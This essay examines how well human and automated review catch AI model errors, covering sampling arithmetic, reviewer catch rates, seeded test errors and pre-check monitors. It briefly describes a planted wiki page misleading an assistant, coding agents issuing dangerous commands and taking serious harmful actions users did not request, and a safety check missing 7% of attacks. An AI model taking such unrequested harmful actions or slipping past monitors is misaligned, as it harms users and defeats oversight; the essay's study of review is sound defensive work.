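If a fraction p of answers are bad, a sample needs about 3/p answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For a fault that affects one answer in 10,000, that is about 30,000 answers, or three full days of the assistant's output.

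The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad output they see. If they recognise only a share s, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − s·p)ⁿ. If s is 35%, the rate at which physicians resisted wrong answers with seemingly supportive citations, reviewers checking 500 answers would find a one-in-1,000 fault only 16% of the time, so finding nothing would be poor evidence that the fault is absent. For a 95% chance of finding it, they would need to check about 8,600 answers instead of 3,000.

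### What careful reviewers still miss

If the officer has time to open every source, she will find the four-week cap on the planted wiki page. The citation is faithful, so only evidence from outside the text would give her a reason to reject it. Physicians in the dermatology study were misled even though no cited passage could truly establish a wrong answer.

She also cannot check a document that the search failed to return. If the company has agreed a higher payment for staff at one site and the assistant finds only the general policy, "twelve weeks" matches a genuine, current source but is wrong for an employee at that site. Experiments provide little evidence of how often reviewers notice such omissions. *What is Human in Judgment?* tested only errors of commission.

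Output review also comes too late to prevent a disclosure that happens when the agent reads the data. Evidence of that disclosure is in the access log, but about half of the organisations in the Illumio survey could not audit every action.

### Whether mandatory review only shifts blame

Critics of mandatory sign-off, such as Resilient Cyber, argue that it often isn't a meaningful safety control. It could also give companies less reason to clean up the document stores that cause errors. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every output, but the volume leaves her a minute or two for each. Almost all of them are fine, so she gets used to approving. When a bad one gets through, the record shows her name, and the company can say it had a control in place.

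The evidence on fatigue supports the middle of this argument, but none of these studies tested the last step, whether companies with mandatory review neglect their documents. In *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix and notes that they worry about their own liability. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome, and that responsibility falls to security by default when nobody else is named.

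Human review adds some safety. Physicians kept about 65% of their right answers when the dermatology agent was wrong, and even the distracted coding testers stopped one dangerous command in seven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, so a named reviewer may check more carefully if she has the time and the sources. The review process can also be changed.

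Reviewers could select outputs by risk, reading fewer of them and choosing those where an error would do the most harm. If the 10,000 daily answers include ten bad ones, and all ten are among 200 answers about pay, a random sample of 50 pay answers has at least a 92% chance of including a bad one. A random sample of 50 from all answers has about a 5% chance. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with fewer, larger decisions, but this is indirect evidence. Selecting by risk also fails if the company misjudges where its faults are.

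**Seeded test errors.** A company can add known errors to the review queue and count how many its reviewers catch. Anthropic's coding experiment did this, and without the seeded errors its 97% approval rate would have been hard to interpret. The catch rate also helps estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If they catch 20% of seeded errors and find six real ones, there were probably about 30 real errors in total, provided that real and seeded errors are equally easy to spot. The experiment did not test whether seeding also makes reviewers more vigilant. The company must make sure that no seeded error reaches an employee.

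If two readers each catch 35% of errors independently, together they catch 58% (1 − 0.65²). But readers who see the same draft and misleading citation tend to make the same mistake. A second reader who answers the question from her own search, without seeing the draft, could also find a missing document.

Evidence is mixed on whether a second opinion improves accuracy. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, physicians using AI did not clearly make better diagnoses than the AI alone.

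Automated pre-checks can examine every output and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the testers blocked 143. The testers stopped only six of the 116 that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 943. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so part of that gap may reflect different kinds of work.

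The check is not a general solution. It missed 7% of attacks in a test by the safety company Apollo Research, even after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the tester experiment. Dangerous commands are easier to recognise than a false severance rule. A pre-check that reads the same wiki page as the assistant will also approve "four weeks", unless it compares the figure with the personnel department's record.
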